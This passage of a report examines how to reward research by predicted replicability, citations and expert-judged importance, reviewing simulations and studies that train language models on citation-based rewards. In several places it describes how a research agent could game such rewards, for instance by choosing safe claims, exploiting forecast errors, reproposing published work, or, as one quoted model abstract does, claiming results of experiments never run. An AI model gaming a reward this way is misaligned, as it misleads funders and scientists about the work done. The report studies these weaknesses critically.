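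The model assumes that importance and replicability are unrelated among the ideas that researchers consider, but nobody has measured whether they are. The loss from switching rewards would be larger if more replicable ideas tend to be less important, and smaller if they tend to be more important. Measuring this would require data on the ideas that researchers reject as well as the ones they publish.

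Replication studies cover only a small part even of published work. The papers in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* all came from relatively prominent journals. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies that met its criteria, but only 24 had a suitable replication. A research agent that searched for the highest scores could produce claims unlike any in these samples.

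### An experiment that could

A direct test would randomly assign research teams to different reward criteria. A funder could recruit several hundred teams and tell each one, before it chose a question, what its grant renewal would depend on. One group would face the existing criteria. For the second, renewal would depend on the predicted replicability of the claims each team published. The third would have to use adequate samples and registered plans but could test any claim. Comparing the last two groups would help separate the benefits of careful methods from the effects of choosing safer claims.

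The funder would then need to measure importance and replicability separately. Experts who didn't know which group a team belonged to could rate how much each claim would matter if it were true. Other forecasters could estimate the probability of each claim before the study began, which would reveal any shift towards claims that people already believed. Replication teams could retest a random sample of claims from each group, including claims with low scores. The funder would need about 250 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter of a standard deviation in rated importance. The experiment should last for several grant cycles, because researchers take time to learn which kinds of research score well.

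Developers could run a faster version with research agents. They could train copies of the same agent on different rewards, in a field such as machine learning where many replications take hours instead of months, and gradually increase the number of candidate claims each agent generated before submitting its best one. If predicted replicability kept rising while the actual replication rate stalled, the agent would be exploiting errors in the forecasts. If the actual rate rose but rated importance fell, the forecasts would be working and the agent would be using them to find safe claims. The results might not carry over to people, who are also motivated by curiosity and reputation, but would show how strongly the reward itself favours safe claims.

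## How high a replication rate science should want

Even if an experiment showed how researchers respond to a reward for replicability, a funder would still have to decide what replication rate to aim for. It should aim for less than 100%. Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, quotes Nosek and colleagues' warning that scientists could get close to 100% by studying only what they already understand well, but that this "would produce nearly zero research progress".

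Even if every claim in a literature were true, one replication in five would fail if each had 80% power. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* therefore objects to a well-known remark that findings which don't replicate are "worse than fairy tales". *The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory* adds that a perfectly reproducible result can be false. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) stresses that the replication rate depends heavily on the criterion for success, so any target also needs to specify that criterion.

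### Replicating before or after publication

Lewandowsky and Oberauer used a simulation to ask when scientists should replicate their findings. The simulated community runs 100 first-round studies, each testing a randomly chosen pairing of an intervention and an outcome. Only 9% of the pairings have a real effect, and each study has a power of 0.8. Under one policy, researchers try to replicate every significant result and publish only those that replicate. Under the other, they publish every significant result immediately, and the community tries to replicate the ones that attract interest. The simulation draws each finding's level of interest at random from the citation counts of real psychology papers, and roughly the top tenth count as interesting.

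The community confirmed the same number of true and interesting effects under both policies. But replicating everything first took about ten more studies, or 10% of the total effort.

On average, the 100 studies produce 11.75 significant results, of which 7.2 are true. Replicating every significant result takes 11.75 more studies, while replicating only the interesting tenth takes about 1.2. Both policies replicate every interesting finding once, so the same number of interesting findings survive. The ten or so extra studies needed to replicate everything check findings that hardly anyone would have used.

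Compulsory replication wastes more effort when a good theory guides the research and the claims are therefore more likely to be true. In Lewandowsky and Oberauer's best simulated case, the theory directs researchers to a block of 16 pairings that contains all nine real effects, so 56% of the hypotheses they test are true. A hundred studies then produce about 47 significant results, and replicating all of them before publication raises the total research effort by nearly 40%. The increase reaches 50% or more if researchers also replicate convincing evidence that an effect is absent. Such evidence matters when a theory predicted the effect.

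By the formula used earlier, about 50% of the papers published under the cheaper policy would replicate, compared with 77% under the policy of replicating first. A funder who judged the two communities by their replication rates would therefore prefer the one that spent more to learn the same amount.

This result depends on which harms the simulation counts. Under the policy that needs fewer experiments, about four false findings stay in print untested, and the simulation doesn't count the harm to people they mislead. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognise this danger and suggest publishing new findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citations and media coverage. Researchers who replicated a finding would become co-authors of the final version, and a failed replication would lead to a public withdrawal. The saving in experiments would also disappear if every finding were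 equally interesting.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack replied in a blog post, *Robust Science with Low Replicability?*, that the simulation is about how many studies scientists should replicate, while the simulation paper's title is about how replicable the original studies should be. Replicability depends largely on statistical power, which the simulation sets at 80%, whereas Schimmack puts the average in social psychology at about 25%. The simulated scientists also avoid questionable practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Schimmack argues that replication matters least under these conditions, because the original results are already fairly trustworthy.

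Schimmack is right about the title, but the finding that replicating after publication takes less effort holds up better than the reply suggests. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also tried a power of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 20%, and the finding remained the same. However, the simulated community found fewer true effects when power was lower and confirmed more false ones when the false-positive rate was higher. The simulation thus supports publishing some findings that will turn out to be false, but gives no reason to tolerate weak methods.

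### What a low rate says about a field

Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, argues that it can be a mistake to take a low replication rate as a sign of careless research, as people often do. The base rate fallacy is interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition is. In a 1978 experiment, researchers asked 60 people at Harvard's medical school how likely it was that someone who tested positive for a disease had it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test is 95% accurate. Almost half said 95%. Only 11 gave the correct answer, which is about 2%.

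Bird applies the same reasoning to a fictional scientist, Prof. S, who works in a new field with little theory to guide her. Only 10% of her hypotheses are true, but her experiments give the right answer 95% of the time, so about 68% of her positive results are true. When other scientists repeat her experiments, roughly a third of her findings fail to replicate, and she looks careless even though her methods are excellent.

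The argument shows that good scientists can have many failed replications, but it doesn't explain the lowest rates on record. If the replications are as accurate as the original experiments, about 65% of Prof. S's findings will replicate, far more than the 36% in the 2015 psychology project. With methods this accurate, the rate would fall to 36% only if about 3% of the hypotheses were true. Pollanen reaches 36% with a more plausible prior of 10%, but has to assume that the original studies had a power of 0.35. Studies with that power miss about two in three real effects, so they aren't high-quality science in Bird's sense. Bird accepts that the crisis has several causes, and Pollanen notes that other combinations of prior and power would fit the figure equally well, so a funder can't tell from the rate alone whether a field is ambitious or sloppy.

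Bird suggests three possible responses to a low replication rate: trust published results less, find hypotheses that are more likely to be true, or demand stronger evidence. Genetics shows how much demanding stronger evidence can achieve. Researchers used to pick a few "candidate" genes that seemed likely to influence a trait and test them at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Pollanen estimates that 2% of those hypotheses were true and that the field produced almost five false positives for every true positive.

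Geneticists then began scanning about a million variants across the whole genome, with a significance threshold of 0.00000005. In Pollanen's example, only 1 in 100,000 of these hypotheses is true, yet 99.4% of the positive results are true. The findings became far more reliable even though each hypothesis was 2,000 times less likely to be true than before. This was practical partly because geneticists can test all the variants in the same group of people, which few other fields can do.

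Rewarding predicted replicability would favor better hypotheses and stronger evidence equally. Researchers could also earn the reward without improving their hypotheses, by asking questions with familiar answers. If funders want the improvement that genetics made, they would do better to reward strict significance thresholds and adequate samples directly.

### False leads and what they cost

Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, go further than Bird and argue that science needs some irreproducible results to progress at the best rate. Researchers can't know in advance which ideas will matter, so they try many in small, inexpensive studies and save the careful, expensive studies for those that look promising. Venture capitalists invest in a similar way. A rule that suppressed every doubtful result would also suppress some valuable ones, including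 "sleeping beauties", whose importance nobody recognises for years.

Early failures can mislead, as they did with Loewi's frog hearts. In the 1820s, Laplace looked for atmospheric tides in decades of pressure readings from Paris and found nothing. The tides exist, but they are barely detectable in Paris.

Shiffrin and colleagues believe that false findings do limited harm in exploratory research because scientists are sceptical readers. The discovery of high-temperature superconductivity in 1986 surprised physicists, but their doubts faded once several other groups replicated it. When a scientist reported signs of cold fusion in 1989, other laboratories failed to confirm the result and eventually dismissed it. In *Perspectives on Scientific Progress and Irreproducibility*, a talk to a US National Academies committee, Shiffrin (2018) even said that replication "should usually fail" when scientists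 do their work correctly.

The evidence for this position is thin. Science has advanced quickly while many results failed to replicate, but it might have advanced faster with fewer failures. Shiffrin and colleagues say they know of no feasible way to measure the speed of progress, so they can't tell whether the present mix of creativity and rigour is close to the best one. Superconductivity and cold fusion were among the most closely watched claims of their time, and most findings get far less scrutiny. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers citing a study that failed to replicate seldom mention the failure.

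False findings can absorb years of work. *Time to do something about reproducibility* calls self-correction "a painfully inefficient process" and describes whole areas of research that began with exciting, prominent papers whose ideas nobody had tested carefully. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, point out that scientists sometimes still cite thoroughly refuted findings, and that a theory's supporters find excuses for keeping it. Pollanen estimates that candidate-gene research took about 100 studies to make one genuine discovery.

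False findings do most of their harm once other people start to build on them. Suppose a laboratory is planning a large project that will be worthless if an earlier claim is false, and a reliable replication would cost a tenth as much as the project. The replication is worth paying for if the claim has more than a 10% chance of being false. If nobody plans to use the claim, the same replication saves nothing. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's policy of replicating what attracts interest follows this logic, provided the replication comes before the large investments.

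### Large studies or many studies

Two groups of psychologists had a similar argument about what reformers had overlooked. Finkel, Eastwick and Reis, in *Replicability and Other Features of a High-Quality Science*, list replicability as one of several things science needs. The others include discovery, several kinds of validity, cumulativeness (whether findings fit together) and consequentiality, which is close to what this report calls research importance. They complain that reformers since 2011 have concentrated on replicability. The journal *Psychological Science*, for example, gave badges for registering a study in advance and for sharing data and materials, but none for developing an intervention that could help people.

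Time, money and participants are limited, so improving one feature of research often means giving up some of another. In an example from Finkel and colleagues, a researcher with 10,000 participants could run one enormous study or several smaller ones on different questions. Requiring very large samples would also favour research that can be done cheaply online over, say, long studies of couples.

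The group's opponents had published a simulation in which larger samples always made science more efficient. Finkel and colleagues noticed that it counted the participants in replications but left out those in the original studies. The table gives the results with both groups included, under the simulation's assumptions that 10% of hypotheses are true, real effects are 0.41 standard deviations, and replicators test every positive result twice with 95% power.

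| Power of original studies | Participants per original study | Original participants per true finding | Replication participants per true finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41 | 1,640 | 1,740 | 3,380 |
| 50% | 93 | 1,860 | 1,180 | 3,040 |
| 80% | 189 | 2,360 | 970 | 3,330 |
| 95% | 311 | 3,270 | 920 | 4,190 |

Small original studies can find true effects with few participants, but they leave replicators with many false positives to check. Larger studies reduce that work but use participants who could have tested other ideas. The total number of participants needed for original studies and replications is lowest when the original studies have about 50% power. The best power is even lower when hypotheses are more likely to be true, because there are fewer false positives to check. Finkel and colleagues are reluctant to turn this into practical advice, since the model leaves out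 the harm done when a small study misses a real effect and researchers abandon the idea.

LeBel, Berger and colleagues, in *Falsifiability Is Not Optional*, reply that replicators could never test every positive result twice. In their revised model, they set aside 5% of all participants for replication and assume that 20% of hypotheses are true. If the original studies have 50% power, 71% of positive results are true, and 57% of the positive results that replicators follow up become confirmed discoveries. If the original studies have 80% power, the figures are 80% and 64%. Higher power is therefore more efficient in this model, and it leaves a more trustworthy literature, in which 83% of findings are true instead of 74%.

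The models lead to different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about how scarce replications are. Finkel and colleagues assume there will be enough replications for every positive result, so testing more ideas leads to more discoveries. LeBel and colleagues assume that replicators can check only a small fraction of positive results, so it matters more that the ones they check are true. The second assumption is closer to how psychology works now. The first model would become more relevant if replication took far fewer resources, as it may in fields where research agents can do it.

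A default of 80% power looks sensible under either assumption. It uses only about 10% more participants than the optimum in the table, and it makes a negative result far easier to interpret. Raising power from 80% to 95% is harder to justify, because it increases the total number of participants by another 26%. LeBel and colleagues also accept that the best level depends on how much good or harm each outcome would do, which may vary between research areas.

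LeBel and colleagues disagree that reform has neglected the other features of good science. They argue that replicability has to come first, because scientists can't work out what causes an effect, or apply it, until they know that it exists. They add that before 2011 psychologists rarely repeated a study closely, preferring to test a finding with new methods or in new settings. When such a test failed, psychologists could blame the changes and keep believing the original claim. LeBel and colleagues recommend starting with a close repetition and then changing the methods step by step, which would test both replicability and generality.

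This is a good argument for making sure that a finding is real before relying on it, but it doesn't justify a larger reward for every increase in the probability of replication. An engineer paid only for strength might build a very strong bridge where nobody wants to go. Finkel and colleagues similarly warn that a field full of replicable but inconsequential findings would be hardly better off than one with weak replicability.

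### What the result is for

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues conclude that nobody knows the optimal replication rate. They expect scientists looking for discoveries to follow many false leads in return for an occasional large reward. When governments or professionals want to act on a finding, high replicability may matter more. Rubin likewise asks what a rate is supposed to be optimal for, and expects the best rate to rise as a topic moves from exploration to application.

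The difference follows from the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a laboratory can follow up a lead for $20,000, and the lead is worth $200,000 if it is true. Following it up makes sense if the lead has more than a 10% chance of being true. Now suppose a health agency is considering a treatment whose harm, if the claim behind it is false, would be four times its benefit if the claim is true. The agency should adopt the treatment only if the claim is more than 80% likely to be true.

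The long shot from the earlier calculations was 61% likely to be true after one positive result, so the laboratory should pursue it, but the agency should not act on it yet. A successful replication would raise the probability to 96%, which would be enough for the agency to act too.

Pollanen calculates how many successful studies a claim needs before it is at least 95% likely to be true. With 80% power and the usual significance threshold, a claim with a 10% prior needs two and a claim with a 1% prior needs three. But each additional test eliminates some true claims. Only 64% of true claims would pass two tests in a row, and 51% would pass three. A regulator might accept that loss to keep a harmful drug off the market, but a funder of early research who required three successes would lose about half of the real discoveries.

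Davis-Stober and colleagues describe two attitudes to the scientific literature that fit these two uses. Some people treat it as a "Book of Truths", which should contain only established facts, while others treat it as a "Book of Conversations", in which scientists exchange ideas that may be wrong. The first attitude suits a vaccine that billions of people will receive, for which Davis-Stober and colleagues recommend large trials at many sites. The second suits exploratory work, but it makes the literature hard for journalists and policymakers to use, and readers can do serious harm if they mistake a tentative idea for an established fact.

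Rewards should give replicability more weight as a result gets closer to practical use. For an exploratory study, a funder could require sound methods and a full report, and ignore the predicted chance of replication. Before a result influences treatment or policy, the funder could pay for an actual replication, because a forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time is a poor basis for either.

Researchers could exploit this arrangement by labelling a study exploratory to avoid the stricter standard and then advertising it as a breakthrough. Shiffrin and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp boundary separates exploratory from applied research, which would make the label hard to police. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's embargo would reduce the temptation, because a provisional paper would get no publicity or citations until the embargo ended. But if nobody tried to replicate the finding, the embargo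 would only delay the problem, because the paper would then become permanent, with a note that it had attracted no interest in replication.

Tyner and colleagues say the real problem is overconfidence. Forecasts could help correct this without being used to reward authors. In six forecasting projects that Rubin compares, people expected about 63% of findings to replicate, and about 50% did. Rubin proposes teaching scientists and the public to expect around 50%. That would correct the average, but readers would still not know which findings to doubt. A journal could instead print a forecast beside each claim, so that it could publish one with a 30% chance of replicating without readers mistaking it for a fact.

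## Adding citations to the reward

Even a funder who set the right standard of replicability would pay researchers nothing extra for asking an important question. The easiest way to change that is to reward citations as well. Databases already count them for almost every paper, so the funder wouldn't need to convene a panel or wait for new studies.

Citations have advantages as an importance score. Authors can't simply declare their own papers important, because the count depends on what many other people choose to use, extend or criticise. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* defends citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that good critics set the standard of taste when they agree. Citations would also help correct the main fault of a replicability reward, because hardly anyone will need to cite another study of a familiar effect.

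### What a citation count misses

Citations take time to accumulate. A paper from the second year of a three-year grant will have few citations when the funder decides whether to renew it. Some papers also attract little notice at first but become very influential later. Counting citations early would encourage researchers to choose questions that others can follow up quickly.

Citation counts also differ between fields for reasons unrelated to importance. In a field of constant size whose papers cite only one another, the average paper receives as many citations as it gives. If papers in one such field list 60 references and papers in another list 20, the first field's papers will average three times as many citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports a difference of this kind in a test built from papers published in 2025. Computer science and physics each had enough papers to make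 300 pairs with citation counts at least 32 apart. Mathematics had enough for only 104 pairs, even with the minimum gap lowered to 12.

A funder can correct for this by comparing papers only within their own field. But then the most cited paper on a trivial subject counts as much as the most cited paper on a vital one, and a research agent could look for a small field where it is easy to come first.

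Within a field, citations partly measure fashion and visibility. According to earlier research reviewed by Dougherty and Horne, papers tend to get more citations if they are on a "hot" topic or if their authors are already well known or have large social networks. Citations even vary with the length of a paper's title and whether the title contains a colon. Dougherty and Horne warn that rewarding citations may lead researchers to work on whatever is fashionable, whether or not it answers a key question in their field.

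A claim also doesn't have to be true to attract citations. In some samples, papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that replicated, and few of the citing papers mentioned the failure.

Finally, authors can raise their own counts by citing their earlier work or by agreeing to cite one another. Suppose ten researchers each publish four papers a year, and every paper cites one paper by each of the other nine. Each researcher gains 9 × 4 = 36 citations a year. Databases can exclude self-citations, but a ring like this is harder to detect because researchers in a small field also have honest reasons to cite one another. Dougherty and Horne note that advice on gaming citation counts is easy to find. A research agent that writes papers wouldn't need colleagues, since it could produce the citing papers itself.

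Combining citations with predicted replicability would help discourage false results, because a popular but doubtful claim would gain from its citations but lose some of that gain through its low replicability score. But the combined reward would still favor fashionable topics. A likely claim on a popular topic would score well on both measures, while an unlikely claim on a neglected topic would score badly on both, no matter how important it would be if true.

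### Forecasting citations instead of waiting

An agent in training needs its reward within minutes or hours, so a developer who wants to use citations has to forecast them. Developers have far more outcomes to learn from when forecasting citations than when forecasting replications, because almost every paper eventually gets a citation count and very few get a replication. They can also check nearly every citation forecast later.

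The reward then becomes a prediction of a proxy, and the errors accumulate. Suppose citations correlate at 0.5 with importance, and forecasts correlate at 0.6 with citations. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, forecasts correlate at only 0.3 with importance. If all three quantities also follow bell curves and an agent keeps the top 1% of its ideas by forecast, those ideas will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the forecast but only 0.8 on importance. The correlation between forecasts and citations is easy to measure, but nobody knows the correlation between citations and importance.

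Citation forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If funders support the projects with the highest forecasts, their topics will gain researchers who cite one another's papers, and the forecasts will look accurate even if the topics were no better than those that lost funding.

### Training a model to predict and pursue citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, which first appeared in March 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to train a model on this kind of reward. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. The researchers trained one language model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used its predictions to train another, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas.

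To make the training data, they took 2.1 million papers that had appeared on a preprint server by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labelled the one with more citations as the better paper. They kept a pair only if their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. Matching by subfield and date removes the most obvious advantages of age and field, but not the effects of fashion and reputation.

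The judge read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise. It wrote eight answers for each pair, and the training algorithm made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward did not directly depend on whether a paper's claims were true. In one sample answer, the judge correctly chose a paper about a training algorithm over one about synthetic data, partly because it predicted that interest in algorithms would last longer.

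The researchers then tested the judge on new pairs. They asked about each pair twice, with the order of the papers swapped, and counted the pair as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. These are the results for the larger of their two main models, which has 30 billion parameters.

| What decided the better paper | Pairs | Before training | After training |
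|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, the much larger model GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. The judge also improved on pairs of papers that shared an author and on pairs about closely related topics, so it had learned more than which authors and topics are popular.

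The tests left out close comparisons. In the first, the papers' citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least 50%. For the peer-review test, the researchers used only the best-rated and worst-rated 10% of submissions each year, and the typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. A funder choosing among decent proposals would face much harder comparisons.

The tests also measured short-term success. The researchers define impact as the citations a paper is expected to receive over all future years, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. The result is good evidence that a model can predict early citations.

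To train Scientific Thinker, the researchers gave a model the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and asked for a follow-up idea in the same form. It produced eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers. A smaller version of the judge compared every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Because all the papers were highly cited, the model trained on popular topics from the start.

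Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training and picked the winner by majority vote. The trained model won 81.5% of comparisons on new papers from the training period and 83.0% on later papers. It also won 54.2% of comparisons with the three judges' own ideas, up from 30.3% before training, but lost more than half of those with one judge, Gemini 3 Pro.

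### Did the tests measure importance?

The evaluators were told to choose which of two ideas would have a higher citation count, although the researchers describe this as judging which had higher potential impact. The judge had received the same instructions during training. The 81.5% therefore shows that a model trained to win comparisons of predicted citations can also win them with different evaluators. That rules out that it had only learned the quirks of one judge, but it doesn't show that the ideas were more important.

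The researchers defend the evaluation on the grounds that the three models' majority vote correctly identified the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs in their benchmark. But those were real papers, and the people who wrote them could not have optimised them for this vote. Scientific Thinker's ideas came from a model trained to win such comparisons, so extremal Goodhart gives us reason to expect the forecasts to be less reliable for them.

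Citation data also explain less of the improvement than the headline result suggests. The researchers trained the same model using an ordinary language model as the judge, without teaching the judge from citation counts, and the trained model still won 73.0% of comparisons. Since 50% would mean no improvement, training against this judge's guesses about citations produced about three quarters of the gain.

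Another weakness is that a judge reading only abstracts can't distinguish a promising idea from a promising result the model made up, so the reward could teach a model to claim more. One of Scientific Thinker's sample abstracts proposes a new way to train reasoning models and reports that it worked in mathematics, programming and scientific problem solving, but nobody had run those experiments. The model's abstract from before training also described imaginary successes, probably because the instructions asked for something like a typical academic abstract. Adding a replicability score wouldn't necessarily help, because a forecaster who read the same abstract might confidently predict that the imaginary result would replicate.

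The researchers acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and that nobody has tested the ideas in practice. They suggest carrying out some of the ideas. A stronger test would be to carry out random samples of the model's ideas from before and after training, then have experts judge how much the results matter without knowing which set they came from.

### A reward model with several signals

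Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found in *IDEAREWARD* that the citation-trained judge did poorly on other measures of quality. They built a benchmark of 3,056 comparisons between research ideas, using a language model to reduce each paper to a short proposal without results, author names or brand names for its methods. In most of the comparisons, peer reviews or citations determined which idea counted as better. In another 100, two experts chose between ideas, at least one of which came from a language model.

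They also trained their own reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs of ideas. About 44% of the pairs came from peer review, 28% from citations and 28% from artificial comparisons, such as an idea against a weakened version of it. The model scores each idea, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that the higher-scoring idea is better. A difference of 1, for example, means a 73% chance.

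The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the evaluators judged correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Citations | Peer review | Experts, human v model ideas | Experts, model v model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 60.6 | 51.6 | 20 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 79 | 82 |
| IdeaReward (best version on citations) | 72.4 | 67.8 | 98 | 94 |

Scientific Judge had the best citation score of the 23 existing evaluators, but it was barely better than guessing on peer review, where it had scored 88.5% in its developers' test. This is partly because these pairs are closer in quality. The proposals also lack the results and finished abstracts that the judge was trained on, which suggests that it relied heavily on them. A funder choosing between proposals, or an agent choosing its next project, has no results to show the judge either.

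The 20% is more worrying. When experts compared a person's idea with a language model's, Scientific Judge usually picked the one the experts had rejected. There were only 50 such pairs, but random guessing would almost never do so badly. General-purpose reward models had the same problem, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a bias towards machine-written text. An agent trained on such a reward could raise its score by making its text sound more machine-written, without improving its ideas.

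People may be better than models at predicting citations. In a pilot check of 200 comparisons, human judges' first choice matched the papers' actual outcomes 84.5% of the time. But the judges were assessing quality instead of predicting citations, and the comparisons came from a pool that used both peer reviews and citations, so the figure doesn't measure how well people forecast citations.

Xin and colleagues checked whether their model, IdeaReward, relied on shortcuts. Choosing the longer proposal would have identified the more cited paper 48.7% of the time, so length can't explain IdeaReward's success. They also assembled 60 pairs, each with a weak human idea and a better one from a language model. The two versions of IdeaReward chose correctly 71.6% and 76.7% of the time, well above chance but far below the 98% to 100% they scored on the ordinary human-versus-model pairs. Some of that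 near-perfect score therefore probably came from recognising human work.

Their test of originality suggests a more obvious way for an agent rewarded for predicted citations to cheat, which is to propose a successful recent paper again. They gave four other evaluators 50 ideas from papers that were already public, and the evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of them as novel. One evaluator found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still rated every idea as novel. IdeaReward wasn't part of this test, but it can't search the literature at all.

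IdeaReward has so far been tested only lightly as a reward. It picked the best of seven ideas on each of 60 topics, and experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of the cases where they had a preference, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training an agent against it for thousands of steps would create far more opportunity to exploit its errors. None of these results shows an agent exploiting a citation reward in practice, but they reveal several weaknesses that an agent could exploit.

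### Scoring ideas by what others later published

Another approach scores ideas using papers published later instead of forecasts. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gave a language model only papers from before June 2023, asked it for research ideas, and compared the ideas with 27,589 AI papers published over the next 30 months. Each paper's score was 0.6 times its citation count (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), plus 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference. Each idea received the score of the highest-scoring paper that closely resembled it, or zero if no paper did.

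Jiang compared 100 ideas from a system that could search the literature with 100 from the same model without search. The ideas generated with search had an average HindSight score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others. A separate language model that rated the ideas directly scored the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas generated with search, those it rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

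This is plausible, since many of the highly rated ideas were grand and vague. But the scoring rule would also produce a negative correlation by itself, because it gives zero to an idea unlike anything that followed, whether the idea was empty or ahead of its time. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias and considers it an acceptable trade-off for measuring how well a system anticipates research trends.

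Two details weaken the results further. The median idea from the system with search scored 0.403, almost the same as the 0.4 a paper gets for appearing at a leading conference, so citations contributed very little to a typical score. The language model was also trained on text up to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. This overlap makes the test less reliable, although Jiang describes it as a safety margin. The paper's leading example of a successful idea resembled IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that appeared in August 2023, so the model might have reproduced it from its training data instead of predicting it.

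Jiang suggests that developers could optimise idea generators for HindSight scores. An agent trained this way would learn to propose work that other people were about to do anyway. If another team would have published the same idea within 30 months, the agent could at most get it published sooner.

Agents already stay close to existing work without such a reward. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from five research-agent systems, each running on five language models, in 12 scientific fields. Although the systems were instructed to produce novel ideas, their ideas within a research area were 7.5% less varied than human papers, on a measure of how much texts differ in meaning. The ideas were also closer to their starting papers than human follow-up studies were. The most capable of the five models, GPT-5.4, produced the least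 varied ideas, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

Tang and Yang estimate an idea's potential impact from the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it. By this measure, the agents' ideas fell in less cited areas than human follow-up papers did. If a developer tried to correct that by rewarding the measure directly, the agent could score well by moving towards the topics that already had the most citations.

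### More citations each, fewer topics overall

Individual researchers can gain citations while science as a whole studies a narrower range of topics. The largest study of this pattern, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues worked with the sociologist James Evans to analyze 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, from early machine learning to chatbots, and found 310,957.

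Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of the citation advantage came from publishing more papers, since they received only about 1.6 times as many citations per paper (4.84 / 3.02). A reward based on total citations would therefore also reward scientists for publishing more.

The team measured breadth by placing each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then calculating how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem without engaging with each other's work.

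Researchers can collect more citations while producing less knowledge. Suppose ten researchers each study a different topic. One topic has plentiful data and a large following, so a paper on it gets 20 citations, while a paper on any other topic gets 10. Suppose also that the first paper on a topic adds 1 unit of knowledge and each further paper adds half as much as the one before. With one researcher on each topic, they produce 10 units of knowledge and receive 110 citations. If they all move to the popular topic, they receive 200 citations but produce only about 2 units of knowledge. Nobody loses citations by moving, and nine of the ten double their count, so a funder who looked only at citations would think the field was doing better.

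The *Nature* study doesn't show that a desire for citations caused the narrowing. The team found that AI use was almost unrelated to how popular or well funded a topic already was, and that the availability of data was a major factor. They also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The 4.63% figure is for AI papers compared with other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. Some of the overlap may also be useful because it helps with replication. The study does show that higher individual citation counts aren't evidence that a practice is good for science as a whole.

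Differences in taste help keep researchers from all choosing the same topic. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals, and some had opposite preferences about the same pair. They point out that citations added up across a field can't represent any one person's taste. If developers trained many research agents on the same citation forecasts, the agents would tend to share one average taste and lose the disagreement that spreads researchers across topics.

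Other studies suggest that AI need not narrow research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were, on average, more novel and more cited, but that the results depended on how researchers used it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. Early-stage drug development has not yet shown the same shift. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI with limited capabilities encourages incremental research, while sufficiently capable AI encourages more novel work.

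The AlphaFold result fits Hao and colleagues' explanation for the narrowing. If scientists who use AI choose subjects that have plenty of data, supplying data on neglected subjects should draw them to those subjects, as the predicted structures seem to have done. A funder worried about breadth could pay for such data directly, whereas a citation reward would give researchers another reason to stay with popular topics.

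## Adding judged importance, and ways to combine it with replicability

A funder who distrusts citations can ask experts how much a claim would matter if it were true. Experts can answer before anyone has had time to cite the work, and they can rate a neglected topic highly. A developer training a research agent can ask a language model the same question many thousands of times. Both then need a rule for combining the ratings with predicted replicability, and the choice of rule depends partly on how good the ratings are.

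### How far experts agree

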